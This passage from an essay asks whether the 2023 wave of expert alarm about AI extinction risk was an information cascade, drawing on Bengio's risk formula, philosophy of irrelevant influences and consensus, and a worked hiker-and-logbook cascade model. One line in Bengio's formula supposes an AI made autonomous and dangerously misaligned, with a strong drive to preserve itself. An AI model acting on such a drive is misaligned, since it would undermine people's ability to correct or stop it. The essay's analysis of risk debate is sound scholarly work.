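This evidence changed his forecast. In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that the two systems had cut his estimate of the time to superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years. He called the new range a 95 percent confidence interval there and a 90 percent one in the other essay, so the numbers are probably rough. Hinton's remark about how much GPT-4 knows is evidence of the same kind.

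Hinton's main argument was about hardware. In the abstract for his autumn 2023 talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he wrote that digital computers use a lot of energy and need precise manufacture, but that exactly the same model can run on physically different machines, which makes it "immortal". Identical copies can also pool what they learn. Bengio wrote that human speech carries about 39 bits per second, while computers can exchange trillions of a model's internal settings.

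All of this was as true of computers in 2013 as it was in 2023, but the argument became alarming only once neural networks seemed able to learn enough for the advantage to matter. Bengio's response to another argument changed in a similar way. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which warns that people could lose control of AI systems whose aims differ from their own. He understood the argument but went on "somehow looking the other way" because he thought it would matter only in the distant future. In 2023 he read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

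A formula in Bengio's FAQ helps to separate what the chatbots showed from what only arguments could supply. He asked readers to estimate the probabilities of four statements, assuming that society and its regulations stay much as they are:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
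- C: if so, someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself.
- D: even then, existing defences will protect people.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)].

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. With made-up values of 50 percent for B, 20 percent for C and 50 percent for D, everything after P(A) multiplies to 0.3. Someone who raised A from 5 to 40 percent after trying GPT-4 would therefore raise the total from 1.5 to 12 percent, an eightfold increase, without becoming any more pessimistic about what superhuman AI would do. (Bengio counted severe damage to democracy and human rights as catastrophic, so the total isn't a probability of extinction.)

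This is probably the best explanation of how people could reasonably change their minds so suddenly when the arguments were old. But the chatbots were evidence mainly about A and left C and D largely open. Andreessen's belief that people will stay in control and Richards and colleagues' checkpoint argument are both about C and D. Someone who thought D almost certain could have been as impressed by GPT-4 as Bengio was and still not have worried much.

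Colleagues' opinions also played a part. Bengio's FAQ begins its summary of reasons with the point that many experts agree superhuman abilities could be only a few years away. He also credited a lecture Hinton gave in Cambridge with explaining why AI that matched people would quickly surpass them. A critic could say that the experts who changed their minds had persuaded each other, and that the public then treated their opinions as independent.

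The dates are a partial answer. Bengio was an early signer of the March pause letter, and Hinton lectured in Cambridge on 25 May, according to *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), a notice from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Bengio was therefore worried enough to act before he heard the lecture. But the two men had known each other's work for decades, and the published record can't rule out that they talked privately before then.

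Bengio also took from Hinton an argument he could examine, not just a verdict. He was like a version of Lackey's Chad who checks Beth's working, so his agreement should count for something. It should count for less than a separate discovery would, because both men now rely on the premise that fast copying and sharing lead to superior intelligence. If that premise is wrong, both are wrong about how soon AI would surpass people.

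Their accounts could also be rationalisations. Bengio admitted that biases probably still affected his thinking, and TIME reported that his first reaction to ChatGPT was "visceral". He also wrote about his 20-month-old grandchild, which shows how much he cared but isn't evidence about AI. But he had a reason to resist the conclusion, because accepting the danger meant accepting that his own research might be destructive. He wrote that some days he wished he could brush the thought away. Wishful thinking would have been more likely to keep him calm.

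### Opinions that people already held

Hinton and Bengio said they had changed their minds, but if Hendrycks was right about the "coming-out", other signers had already been concerned in private. Kuran's idea of preference falsification explains how people who had hidden their views could all seem to change their minds at once.

Suppose ten researchers in a laboratory all privately fear that AI could be catastrophic, but each will say so only after a certain number of colleagues have. The first needs nobody to go before them, the second needs one person, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. Once the first speaks, the second does too, then the third, until all ten have spoken. But if the second researcher needed two people to go first instead of one, the first would speak and nobody would follow. The researchers' private opinions are the same in both cases, but a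 visitor would hear ten of them express concern in the first and only one in the second.

If AI researchers were like this before 2023, their earlier silence and sudden outspokenness are poor evidence that they went from calm to panic. A small push could have been enough to make them speak up, and ChatGPT, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation were all bigger than that.

If researchers were voicing a worry they already held, their anonymous answers before 2023 should have shown more worry than their public statements, and private worry should then have risen much less than public worry. AI Impacts had surveyed researchers anonymously in 2022, and many of them gave extinction a probability well above zero. Private and public worry should have risen together if the chatbots had persuaded researchers, whereas private worry should have lagged behind if alarm had become fashionable.

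If the surge released opinions that people had been hiding, those with least to lose should also have spoken first. Hinton fits this in one respect, since he was 75 and, as Sara Brown reported for the MIT Sloan School of Management, left Google partly because of his age. But he also said that he had changed his views suddenly, so he can't have been hiding this one for long. Bengio isn't a good example either, because he had put Russell's warning out of his own mind rather than concealing it from others. The case for a release of hidden opinion therefore depends on less famous researchers, whose earlier views are harder to trace.

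The case also depends on how strongly a signature indicates what the signer believes. Signing a statement takes a few seconds, and some people may have added their names out of politeness or to be in distinguished company. A defender can answer that signing was supposed to be easy by the end of May. The claim is that speaking up used to be hard, that it became easier, and that people then said what they had long thought.

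That answer removes the contradiction but doesn't supply evidence. If signing was easy and carried little risk, long-standing worriers would have signed, but so would recent converts and some people with no strong opinion, so the list doesn't show how many there were of each. Harder or riskier acts are better evidence of what people believe. Bengio, whose research career began in 1986, wrote publicly that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore the harmful uses of his work. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but about a belief he had formed recently rather than one he had been hiding.

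The statement gave no probability, and Bengio argued that even a small probability of catastrophe deserves serious attention because so much is at stake. A researcher who put the risk at 1 percent and one who put it at 50 percent could both have signed honestly. To learn which estimate was typical, someone would have had to ask each signer privately for a probability, preferably both before and after ChatGPT's release.

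## The case that how a belief spread leaves its truth open

Critics of the 2023 surge took the way concern spread as a reason to believe less in the danger, and defenders took the experts' concern as a reason to believe more. A third possible view is that a cascade doesn't show whether the danger is real. On this view, judging whether AI could cause human extinction requires evidence that doesn't depend on how many people are worried, such as what AI systems can do, whether engineers can control them and how far machines rely on human labour.

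### The genetic fallacy and its limits

Suppose a fortune teller tells a man that the mole on his back is cancerous, and he believes her. His brother says the mole must be harmless because the idea came from a fortune teller. The brother has committed the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. Fortune tellers can't diagnose moles, but that is no evidence that this one is harmless. Someone who infers that AI is harmless because newspapers spread the fear of it makes the same mistake.

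The brother is right, though, that the man's belief rests only on the fortune teller's word, which is no better evidence than the forwarded warnings about the bakery. But if a biopsy finds melanoma, it no longer matters that he first heard it from a fortune teller.

Some causes of a belief are also good reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, begins with his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy, which he holds because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen, usually a boy's name. The memory explains his belief and also supports it. So the accusation "you just believe that because you read it in the paper" depends heavily on the word "just". It works only if nothing else supports the belief and the newspaper is a poor guide to the truth.

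### Irrelevant influences

Philosophers call a cause of a belief an "irrelevant influence" if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, points out that the same fact can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. Elise's birth in San Francisco may have shaped her views on gay rights but has no bearing on whether those views are correct, though it is relevant to someone else's belief about where she was born.

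Vavova's main example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which are true by definition ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him.

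Upbringing, schooling or chance has influenced almost everything people believe. If such influences always made a belief irrational, hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that they never matter. On this view, Cohen either has good reasons for his belief or he doesn't, and if he does, he can consider himself lucky to have studied where people taught him those reasons.

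Vavova thinks Dworkin's view leads to absurd results. Suppose a woman learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. She has learned something about herself and nothing about Maine, but she should still doubt her belief, just as she should if an atlas gave Augusta as the capital. Silva (2018) also argues in *Etiological information and diminishing justification* that information about a belief's origin can weaken its justification. One of his examples is a theist who learns that her faith is due to her religious upbringing.

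White argues that worries about the origins of a belief are really worries about disagreement. On his view, Cohen should be troubled because equally able people at Harvard think he is wrong, or would think so if they existed. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed a whole country so that nobody disagreed, citizens who found out should still doubt what he had made them believe. If she is right, people who got their fear from the news in 2023 would have had reason to worry about its origin even if LeCun had signed the extinction statement and no famous expert had disagreed with it.

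Vavova's account of when people should worry about what influenced their beliefs starts with an imaginary experiment. A woman watches a short video, then reads data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, a subject she knows nothing about. She finds the data so compelling that she buys her grandmother a puppy. She then gets an email saying that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that pushed them towards one reading of the data, and that all of those participants ended up believing what the cues suggested. The experimenters won't tell her which video she saw.

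She can't take reassurance from how compelling the data seemed, because they would have seemed compelling whether or not she saw the cues. To use made-up numbers, suppose she first thought pet therapy was as likely to work as not, and the data took her to 90 percent. If she saw the cues, her reading of the data is worthless and she should go back to 50 percent. If she is equally likely to have seen them or not, she should be at about 70 percent. The experimenter could also have seen hidden cues, as anybody could, but she has no evidence that she did, so she needn't change her view.

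Vavova generalises this into the principle that someone with good independent reason to think she is mistaken about a claim must, as far as she can, revise her confidence in it accordingly. An independent reason can't rest on the claim itself or on the arguments and evidence that led her to it. Being mistaken includes being irrational, unreliable or overconfident, as well as being wrong. The principle doesn't set the size or direction of the revision, because both depend on how the influence worked.

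White considered a stricter rule, under which people must revise their beliefs unless they have independent reason to think they are reliable. He was suspicious of it because it leads to general scepticism, since nobody can show from scratch that they aren't a brain in a vat. Vavova rejects it too. Applied to 2023, the rule would have undermined nearly everyone's view of extinction risk, including the view that it was negligible, because nobody had a record of forecasting such things. Vavova's principle undermines fewer views, but it affects both sides. AI researchers' poor record of predicting progress gave anyone relying on their forecasts, whether frightened or calm, an independent reason to be less sure.

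### Three people in 2023

Suppose a teacher followed the headlines through the spring and by June gave AI a 20 percent chance of wiping out humanity. A friend then shows her that frightening articles about AI draw several times as many readers as reassuring ones. This is like the experimenters' email. It gives her good reason, independent of her views on AI, to believe that the news she read made the danger look more certain than the evidence did.

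She should lower her estimate, but not to zero. Some of those headlines accurately reported that Hinton and Bengio were worried, and experts' opinions are evidence. She should keep as much of her worry as the experts' views support, including the views of those who disagreed, and drop whatever came from repetition and magazine covers. That might leave her closer to 3 percent, the earlier average of the experts' views, than to 20.

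A lawyer in the same town was also alarmed by the headlines, and she spent the summer reading the arguments. The fact that a headline prompted her reading doesn't count against her belief, just as a poster for a lecture doesn't count against the lecture. But she may have started out frightened, and fear could have made weak arguments look strong to her. She may also have read mostly alarmed writers, because they were the ones in the news. If she replies that the arguments really are good, she is giving the same kind of answer that the woman with the puppy would like to give.

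However, the lawyer hasn't had an email telling her there is an even chance she misread the evidence. She knows only that she might have. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls situations like hers "gray cases". Learning about the irrelevant factor gives a person cause for concern and a practical reason to address it, but doesn't justify giving up the belief. The lawyer could read the best sceptics, such as Richards and colleagues. She could also give the arguments to a colleague who had ignored the news and see whether he found the same steps convincing. If he did, she would have an independent reason to trust her own reading.

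A programmer who had been worried since 2014 didn't get his belief from the 2023 surge, so calling the surge a cascade is no objection to that belief. But the surge may have made him more confident. If his credence rose from 10 to 30 percent only because he liked having others agree with him, the extra 20 points are as poorly supported as the teacher's fear.

The programmer could also have Cohen's problem. Suppose he works at a laboratory where nearly everyone is worried about AI, while an equally able friend works at one where hardly anyone is. He suspects that he would be as calm as she is if he had gone there instead. At least one of the laboratories is probably giving its staff a mistaken view of the risk, and it could well be his, so he needs some independent reason to think that his is the better place to judge. He can't argue that AI is dangerous and that his laboratory must therefore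 be the better place, just as Cohen can't argue that the distinction is sound and that Oxford must therefore be the better school.

Vavova imagines that Cohen, who studied at Oxford, learned that Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. Quine, was highly charismatic, whereas Oxford's A. J. Ayer was a bore. Charisma would then have been more likely to sway students at Harvard, and Cohen could worry less about his own belief. The programmer could also worry less if he discovered that his friend's managers punish anyone who raises safety concerns. But his friend might discover that the programmer's managers punish anyone who laughs at those concerns. Both may also have chosen employers who already agreed with them, in which case their workplaces didn't cause their beliefs.

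### Reasons people have and reasons they believe for

Even if there are good arguments for worrying about AI, they don't support the teacher's belief, because she has never read them. A defender of the surge who answers the charge of a cascade by citing those arguments therefore hasn't shown that her belief is justified.

Reading the book might not be enough either. Suppose the man with the mole reads his biopsy report, which says that he has melanoma, but he trusts the fortune teller so completely that he would have ignored a report that said the mole was harmless. The report gives him an excellent reason to believe that he has cancer, but that isn't why he believes it. Philosophers say that he has propositional justification, meaning he has good reasons available, but lacks doxastic justification, which requires believing because of those reasons. The distinction applies to calm people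 as well. Bengio understood Stuart Russell's argument about losing control of AI for several years before he acted on it, so he had a reason to be concerned that didn't make him concerned until 2023.

People can come to be justified in a belief they caught from others because what sustains a belief can change after it forms. White is describing what supports his belief now when he says that his memory of the baby's name is largely what "sustains" his conviction. The lawyer's belief began with a headline, but by autumn she may hold it because of the arguments. If she does, and the arguments are good and she has assessed them fairly, she is as justified as someone who found the same arguments without seeing the headline. That doesn't mean she was justified in April.

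Someone who caught her concern about AI from other people can test whether it now rests on the arguments. Suppose she learned that the case for humans losing control of AI contained a fatal error, but her friends and the journalists she reads were as frightened as ever. If she would calm down, her concern rests on the arguments. If she would look for another argument for the same conclusion, the arguments probably serve to make a belief she caught from others look respectable.

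The test isn't perfect. She might have two adequate supports, the arguments and Hinton's word, and either alone could keep her worried. People are also bad at predicting how they would react. We learn more from how they actually react when an argument they relied on fails, or when AI progress is faster or slower than they expected.

The test also applies to how strongly she believes. If the arguments support a credence of 5 percent and the general alarm took her to 40, reading carefully can justify her in believing at 5 percent, but the other 35 points still come from the alarm. This may be common among people who look into a subject after becoming frightened of it, because they find that the fear has some basis and stop checking how much.

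### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

The teacher might not have time to read the arguments, and might hope to rely on agreement among experts instead. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, describes several ways in which experts can agree without knowing. They can be right by luck, like someone who looks at a broken watch at the one moment when it shows the correct time. They can share a bias. They can also agree in public for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In 1956, for example, leading geneticists drafted a report for the US National Academy of Sciences that hid major disagreements among them about safe levels of atomic radiation. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject as their own, and they thought the public couldn't cope with scientific uncertainty.

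Miller argues that a consensus probably reflects knowledge when the experts share basic standards, when varied lines of evidence seem to support their conclusion, and when the experts are socially diverse. Another of Miller's works, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, describes a rival account by the philosopher Aviezer Tucker. For Tucker, knowledge best explains a consensus if nobody coerced it and the group is large and "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that no subgroup shares something else, such as an interest or an ideology, that could explain why its members agree.

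Both accounts assume that a consensus exists, and AI researchers had none about extinction in 2023. Tucker thinks that a single dissenting expert is enough to prevent a consensus. Miller finds this too strict. If each of 100 people is 95 percent likely to accept a claim, more than 90 will almost certainly accept it, but the chance that all of them will is less than 1 percent. He therefore allows for a few marginal dissenters, like the handful of scientists who deny that HIV causes AIDS, but LeCun was hardly marginal. The extinction statement could not have shown a consensus by itself either, because people who disagree with a statement don't sign it.

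Still, Miller treats his conditions as matters of degree, so they can help to show how much the signatures were worth.

**Coercion** is the easiest condition to check. Tucker's example of a coerced consensus is the Soviet Union, where biologists who rejected Trofim Lysenko's theory of adaptation risked being sent to the Gulag. Nobody who refused to sign the 2023 statements faced anything similar. Pressure from bosses might account for some junior employees' signatures, but not for the professors'.

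**Shared standards.** Miller's example of a hollow agreement is the document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. Delegates could all accept it partly because terms such as "women's empowerment" and "reproductive rights" were open to different interpretations. The pause letter, with its mixture of worries, has the same weakness. The extinction statement is better because it names one outcome, but its signers had no agreed way to calculate the risk, and so no way to show whose estimate was wrong. Physicists who disagree about what quantum mechanics means still use the same equations and make the same predictions.

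Scientists trust a pattern more when they see it through several types of microscope, because different instruments are unlikely to produce the same false image. The signers' evidence included both the chatbots' abilities and arguments about machines whose goals differ from ours, but in Bengio's formula these bear on different steps towards catastrophe, so they don't confirm each other as the microscopes do. The argument fails if any step does, and in 2023 there was little experimental evidence about the step that sceptics doubted most, which was whether people would lose control.

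**Social diversity.** Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, supported by several kinds of study. Anyone who learned that tobacco companies had funded all the studies should stop trusting the consensus, however good the studies looked. The extinction statement's signers were more diverse. They included the heads of three AI companies, but also Hinton, who had left Google, academics at many universities, and people from far outside the industry, such as the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. Outsiders have no AI company to promote, but most of them also know much less about AI, so many may have relied on the same few experts as the teacher.

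The philosopher Jacob Stegenga disagrees with Miller about diversity. He thinks that rigorous methods for assessing evidence can serve the same purpose, and that too much diversity can interfere with those methods. That may be right in medicine, where researchers have well-developed methods for weighing trials. In 2023 nobody had comparable methods for assessing extinction risk from AI, so a reader had little to go on except the signers' backgrounds.

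The hardest of Tucker's requirements to meet is that no subgroup's agreement has another explanation. Critics had suggested self-interested motives for both executives and researchers. Tucker thinks it unlikely that many different biases would all push people towards the same conclusion. Miller thinks this happens quite often, and the philosopher Miriam Solomon agrees.

Miller's example is stomach ulcers. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess acid caused them. An influential paper had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria were responsible, and physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies also had little reason to prefer a single course of antibiotics to antacids that patients would keep taking. These separate influences all favoured the wrong answer. In 1984 Barry Marshall tried to change his colleagues'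 minds by infecting himself with the bacteria and curing himself with antibiotics, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Tucker has since published a rebuttal of the criticism, so philosophers haven't settled how often biases combine in this way.

Andreessen's Baptists-and-bootleggers story is the same kind of explanation. It doesn't fit Hinton well, but a reader couldn't tell from the list how many signers it did fit.

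The signatures therefore meet some of these conditions partly and others hardly at all, so they are weak grounds for inferring that the danger was real, though they give no reason to infer that it wasn't. Most experts opposed the correct bacterial theory of ulcers when Marshall infected himself.

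## How much evidence a cascade carries

If the signatures of 2023 were weak evidence of danger, it would help to know how weak. The economists who defined information cascades in 1992 also built a model that puts a number on how much evidence a cascade carries, and its assumptions are simple enough to check by hand. They revisited it with the economist Omer Tamuz in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of thirty years of research.

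### Hikers and a logbook

Suppose hikers stop one at a time at a mountain hut with a spring. Half the springs in the region are unsafe, and nobody can tell which by looking. Each hiker has one test strip, which gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. After testing the water, each hiker writes "safe" or "unsafe" in the hut's logbook, whichever seems more probable, and tosses a coin if the two seem equally probable. Later hikers can read the earlier entries but can't see what the earlier strips showed.

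Ann arrives first, and her strip shows "unsafe". That result is 1.5 times as likely at an unsafe spring as at a safe one (0.6/0.4). Her odds that the spring is unsafe go from 1:1 to 1.5:1, a probability of 60 percent, so she writes "unsafe".

Bob knows from her entry what her strip showed, because she had no other evidence. If his strip also shows "unsafe", he writes "unsafe". If it shows "safe", the two strips cancel out and he tosses a coin.

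Carol finds two entries of "unsafe", but her own strip shows "safe". She can be sure what Ann's strip showed but not what Bob's did, since he may have tossed a coin. The chance of two such entries is 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4/2) = 0.48 at an unsafe spring and 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 0.28 at a safe one. Together, the entries have a likelihood ratio of 0.48/0.28, or about 1.71, in favor of "unsafe". Her own strip has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of "safe", which leaves her with odds of about 1.14 to 1, or a 53 percent probability, that the spring is unsafe. She therefore sensibly writes "unsafe" despite her own strip.

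Carol would have written "unsafe" whatever her strip showed, so Dan, who comes next, learns nothing from her entry. He is in the same position and does the same, as does everyone after him. The logbook could fill with hundreds of warnings that all rest on Ann's strip and, to a small extent, on Bob's.

Carol is one of Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors, although she has weighed everything she knows correctly.

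Knowing about cascades wouldn't help Carol either. *Logical Models of Informational Cascades* (Baltag, Christoff and colleagues, 2013) shows that perfect reasoners who understand the whole set-up, including the danger of a cascade, can still fall into one. Even if Carol thought she was probably in a cascade, she would still do best to write "unsafe".

### How often the herd is right

Let p be the accuracy of a strip. The first two entries can agree and be right, agree and be wrong, or differ:

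P(both right) = p × [p + (1 − p)/2] = p(1 + p)/2

P(both wrong) = (1 − p) × [(1 − p) + p/2] = (1 − p)(2 − p)/2

P(they differ) = p(1 − p)

If they differ, they cancel out, and the next two hikers start afresh. With p at 0.6 this happens 24 percent of the time, so the chance that no herd has formed after ten hikers is 0.24 to the fifth power, which is less than one in a thousand. Some pair will eventually agree, and everyone after that pair will copy it. The chance that the herd is right is therefore the chance that a pair is right given that it agrees:

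P(herd is right) = p(1 + p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

Dividing the first probability above by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a herd:

Likelihood ratio = p(1 + p) / [(1 − p)(2 − p)]

The number of hikers appears in neither formula. A unanimous logbook has the same likelihood ratio after two entries as after two thousand.

| Accuracy of one strip | Chance that the herd is right | Likelihood ratio of one strip | Likelihood ratio of the herd |
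| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 63% | 1.5 | 1.71 |
| 70% | 75% | 2.33 | 3.05 |
| 80% | 86% | 4 | 6 |

The herd is only slightly more reliable than one hiker using her own strip. If strips are 60 percent accurate and 101 hikers write down what theirs showed, a later visitor who goes with the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If the hikers write only "safe" or "unsafe", the herd is right 63 percent of the time, because nearly all the information from their strips goes unrecorded.

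The second formula also shows that the herd's small amount of evidence comes entirely from Ann and Bob. It multiplies p/(1 − p), from Ann's strip, by (1 + p)/(2 − p), from Bob's entry. At 60 percent accuracy, these factors are 1.5 and about 1.14. Carol, Dan and everyone after them each contribute a factor of 1.

The numbers depend a little on the assumption that Bob flips a coin when his strip conflicts with Ann's entry. If people in his position always go with their own strip, his entry is as informative as Ann's, and the herd's ratio at 60 percent accuracy rises from 1.71 to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Baltag and colleagues used this rule and mention some evidence that most people follow it. In their example, where each signal is right two times in three, a cascade is four times as likely to be right as wrong. Under either rule, the herd provides at most as much evidence as two people's strips.

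### What an outsider should conclude

Suppose a woman who has never been to the hut has heard that the region's water is good, and thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the hut's spring is unsafe. A friend sends her a photograph of the logbook, which has ten entries, all "unsafe".

If she treats the entries as ten separate tests, she multiplies her odds of 1 to 19 by 1.5 ten times, a factor of about 58, and ends at a probability of roughly 75 percent. If she realises that the hikers could read each other's entries, she multiplies by 1.71 once and ends at about 8 percent. Under the rule without the coin, she would end at about 11 percent.

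Suppose she doesn't know whether the hikers read the logbook before writing in it, and thinks it as likely as not. Her estimate should still be about 8 percent, rather than halfway between 8 and 75 percent, because unanimity among people with poor evidence is a strong sign that they were copying. Ten independent strips that are right 60 percent of the time would all correctly show "unsafe" less than 1 percent of the time, whereas two entries that agree are enough to make a whole chain unanimous when hikers copy.

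These calculations are only an illustration, because the hikers started from even odds and she started from 5 percent. If the hikers had also started from 5 percent, Ann's strip would have raised her estimate to only about 7 percent, so she and everyone after her would have written "safe" in the logbook, even if every strip had shown "unsafe". Something like this could have kept AI researchers quiet before 2023 even if none of them feared for their reputation. Each might have noticed faint signs of danger, thought them too weak to mention, and taken everyone else's silence to mean that nobody had noticed any.

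But people can sign a statement about extinction without thinking extinction more likely than not. Suppose they start at 5 percent and sign if their estimate rises at all. Their choices then follow the same pattern as the hikers', and the likelihood ratio of 1.71 applies to them too. If they sign only at 10 percent or more, a 60 percent strip isn't enough to make the first person sign, so a chain of signatures can't start unless somebody has stronger evidence.

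Some people in 2023 probably had better evidence about AI risk than others. Bikhchandani and colleagues' review discusses "fashion leaders", people whom others believe to be better informed. If Ann chooses first and her evidence is even slightly better than everyone else's, Bob should copy her instead of tossing a coin when his own evidence conflicts with hers. The record of choices then contains only her evidence. According to the Talmud, the judges of the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority so that the juniors couldn't simply follow their elders. The organisers of the extinction statement instead showed it to Hinton and a few other famous experts first.

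That makes the later signatures worth less, but the evidence could still be as good as the leader's. If Ann has a strip that is right 90 percent of the time, her reading has a likelihood ratio of 9, and the woman with the photograph should go from 5 percent to about 32 percent, even if all the other hikers only copied Ann. So even if the surge was a cascade, the outsider shouldn't necessarily stay near 8 percent. She should ask how good the first few signers' evidence was and ignore how many people signed after them.

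### Where the model fits 2023 badly

The hikers can write only one of two words. Many people who spoke about AI in 2023 gave probabilities or explained their reasons, which can keep a cascade from hiding information.

Suppose the hikers write down how likely they think it is that the spring is unsafe. Ann writes 60 percent. Bob's strip agrees with hers, and he writes 69. Carol will then write 77 if her strip shows "unsafe" and 60 if it shows "safe", so Dan can work out her result from her number. In the same way, the 101st hiker can work out all 100 earlier results from the logbook. Carol's belief depends on her strip in both versions. In the first, she believed 53 percent but could not write it down, so people's actions formed a cascade but their beliefs did not.

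A few extra options aren't always enough to prevent this. Bikhchandani and colleagues add a middle choice, which for the hikers would be "can't tell". They assume that large mistakes are disproportionately worse than small ones and that signals are right 70 percent of the time. Ann then does best to write "can't tell" whatever her strip shows, and so does everyone after her. The extinction statement offered even fewer options, since people could only sign it or not. That makes it a much worse guide to what researchers thought than Hinton's or Bengio's explanations, which other researchers could check.

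Sharing numbers can also mislead people, because they may count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the first two strips show "unsafe" and the next two show "safe". Ann writes 60 percent and Bob writes 69. Carol wrongly treats their numbers as separate evidence, although Bob's already includes Ann's. She multiplies the two sets of odds, adjusts for her own strip and writes 69 percent, when she should have written 60. Dan makes the same mistake with three numbers and writes 84 percent. He should have written 50, because the four strips are evenly split.

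This is a belief cascade, in which stated probabilities climb because people count each other's probabilities as new evidence. The hikers in the first story ended up with the right amount of confidence, but Dan is badly overconfident here, although he has seen more informative entries than they had. Someone who read five worried interviews in May 2023 and became more worried after each could have made the same mistake if the interviewees had been reading each other. That reader's credence would be too high even if the danger was real.

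Some people also have much stronger evidence than others. Suppose a chemist reaches the hut with a kit that is right 95 percent of the time, and it shows "safe". Her result has a likelihood ratio of 19, which outweighs the herd's 1.71, so she writes "safe" under a long column of warnings. A later hiker who knows that chemists sometimes pass through can infer that she was one, because nobody with an ordinary strip would have broken the pattern. To that hiker, her entry is stronger evidence than all the warnings combined.

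Bikhchandani and colleagues report a general result of this kind by the economists Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen. If there is no limit to how strong a person's private signal can be, the group almost certainly settles on the truth eventually. If there is a limit, it can get stuck on the wrong answer. But even without a limit, learning can be extremely slow, and nobody can tell from data whether very strong signals are rare or don't exist. No kit could test for extinction risk in 2023, so even the best-informed engineers may have been closer to Carol than to the chemist.

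The example suggests that a well-informed person who goes against a herd probably has reasons of their own, whereas someone who joins it may not. LeCun's refusal to sign should therefore have counted for more than any one late signature, though he could also have refused out of overconfidence or because of his position at Meta.

Finally, new public information can break a cascade. Suppose that after a hundred warnings, a ranger pins a notice to the hut door reporting that one more ordinary strip showed "safe". The hikers' odds of danger drop from 1.71 to about 1.14. If the next hiker's own strip shows "safe", she will write "safe", because her strip is now enough to bring the odds below even. One more strip can break the cascade because the hundred entries contained little more than one hiker's evidence.

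Even the possibility of change can have this effect. In another of the review's examples, there is a 5 percent chance that the right answer has changed after the hundredth person. The next person goes back to relying on their own signal, and the chance that the crowd ends up on the other side is over 9 percent, higher than the chance that the right answer has changed. AI companies release new models every few months, so the 2023 surge should have been easy to reverse if it was purely an information cascade.

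Concern can last without resting on evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that pressure to conform, unlike an information cascade, tends to make behaviour stable. If hikers who wrote "safe" got angry letters, the ranger's notice might change what they believed but not what they wrote in the logbook. Persistent concern would therefore count against an information cascade but not against a reputational one.

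### What people do in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the model with real people in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, the experiment that most later ones copy. They drew balls from one of two urns without telling participants which. Both urns held balls of the same two colours, but a different colour made up two-thirds of each. Participants took turns seeing one ball privately and guessing aloud which urn it came from, and were paid for correct guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses were lopsided enough to start one.

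But people followed the crowd less than the model predicts. *The Independence Thesis in Practice* (Rich and Liu 2024) reexamined Anderson and Holt's figures. When a participant's own ball pointed one way and the evidence as a whole pointed the other, 26 percent of guesses went with the ball. Only 4 percent of guesses matched neither, so most of the 26 percent were probably not slips.

Georg Weizsäcker pooled data from 13 such experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010). He estimated which choice would have paid best in each situation and compared it with what people chose. When the best choice was to follow others against their own signal, most people got it wrong. They earned on average 53 percent of what they could have earned, which Weizsäcker describes as only slightly more than they would have made by choosing at random. The average participant went against their own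 signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although any odds above even would have justified doing so.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, disputed Weizsäcker's method. He had used the data to estimate how reliable the signals were, although the experimenters had told the participants the true figure. Chance variation in the draws could therefore make a sensible choice look like a mistake. This weakens his conclusion about how rational people are, but it doesn't account for the 26 percent in Anderson and Holt's experiment, because that comparison used the true odds.

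If people do rely too much on their own signals, a crowd contains more evidence than the model implies. Suppose hikers in Carol's position follow their own strip 26 percent of the time when it conflicts with the logbook. Each later "unsafe" then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 instead of 1. Ten unanimous "unsafe" entries would raise the estimate of the woman with the photograph from 5 to about 13 percent, compared with 8 percent in the original model.

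In a crowd like that, a very long unanimous logbook would be strong evidence. It would also be very unlikely, because some hikers with contrary strips would say so. The outsider needs to see those contrary entries, and a list of signatures omits them. If a hundred people with independent evidence were asked to sign and only ten did, so few signatures would be a reason for calm. Readers of the extinction statement could not tell how many people had seen it and declined to sign.

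In an experiment reported in Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck's *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, participants could see how many people before them had chosen to invest, but not how many had declined. Some ignored their own signals and declined to invest, forming cascades that should not occur in theory. This suggests that people infer too much from a low count. If so, the error would have held back alarm about AI in the years when few researchers had spoken up.

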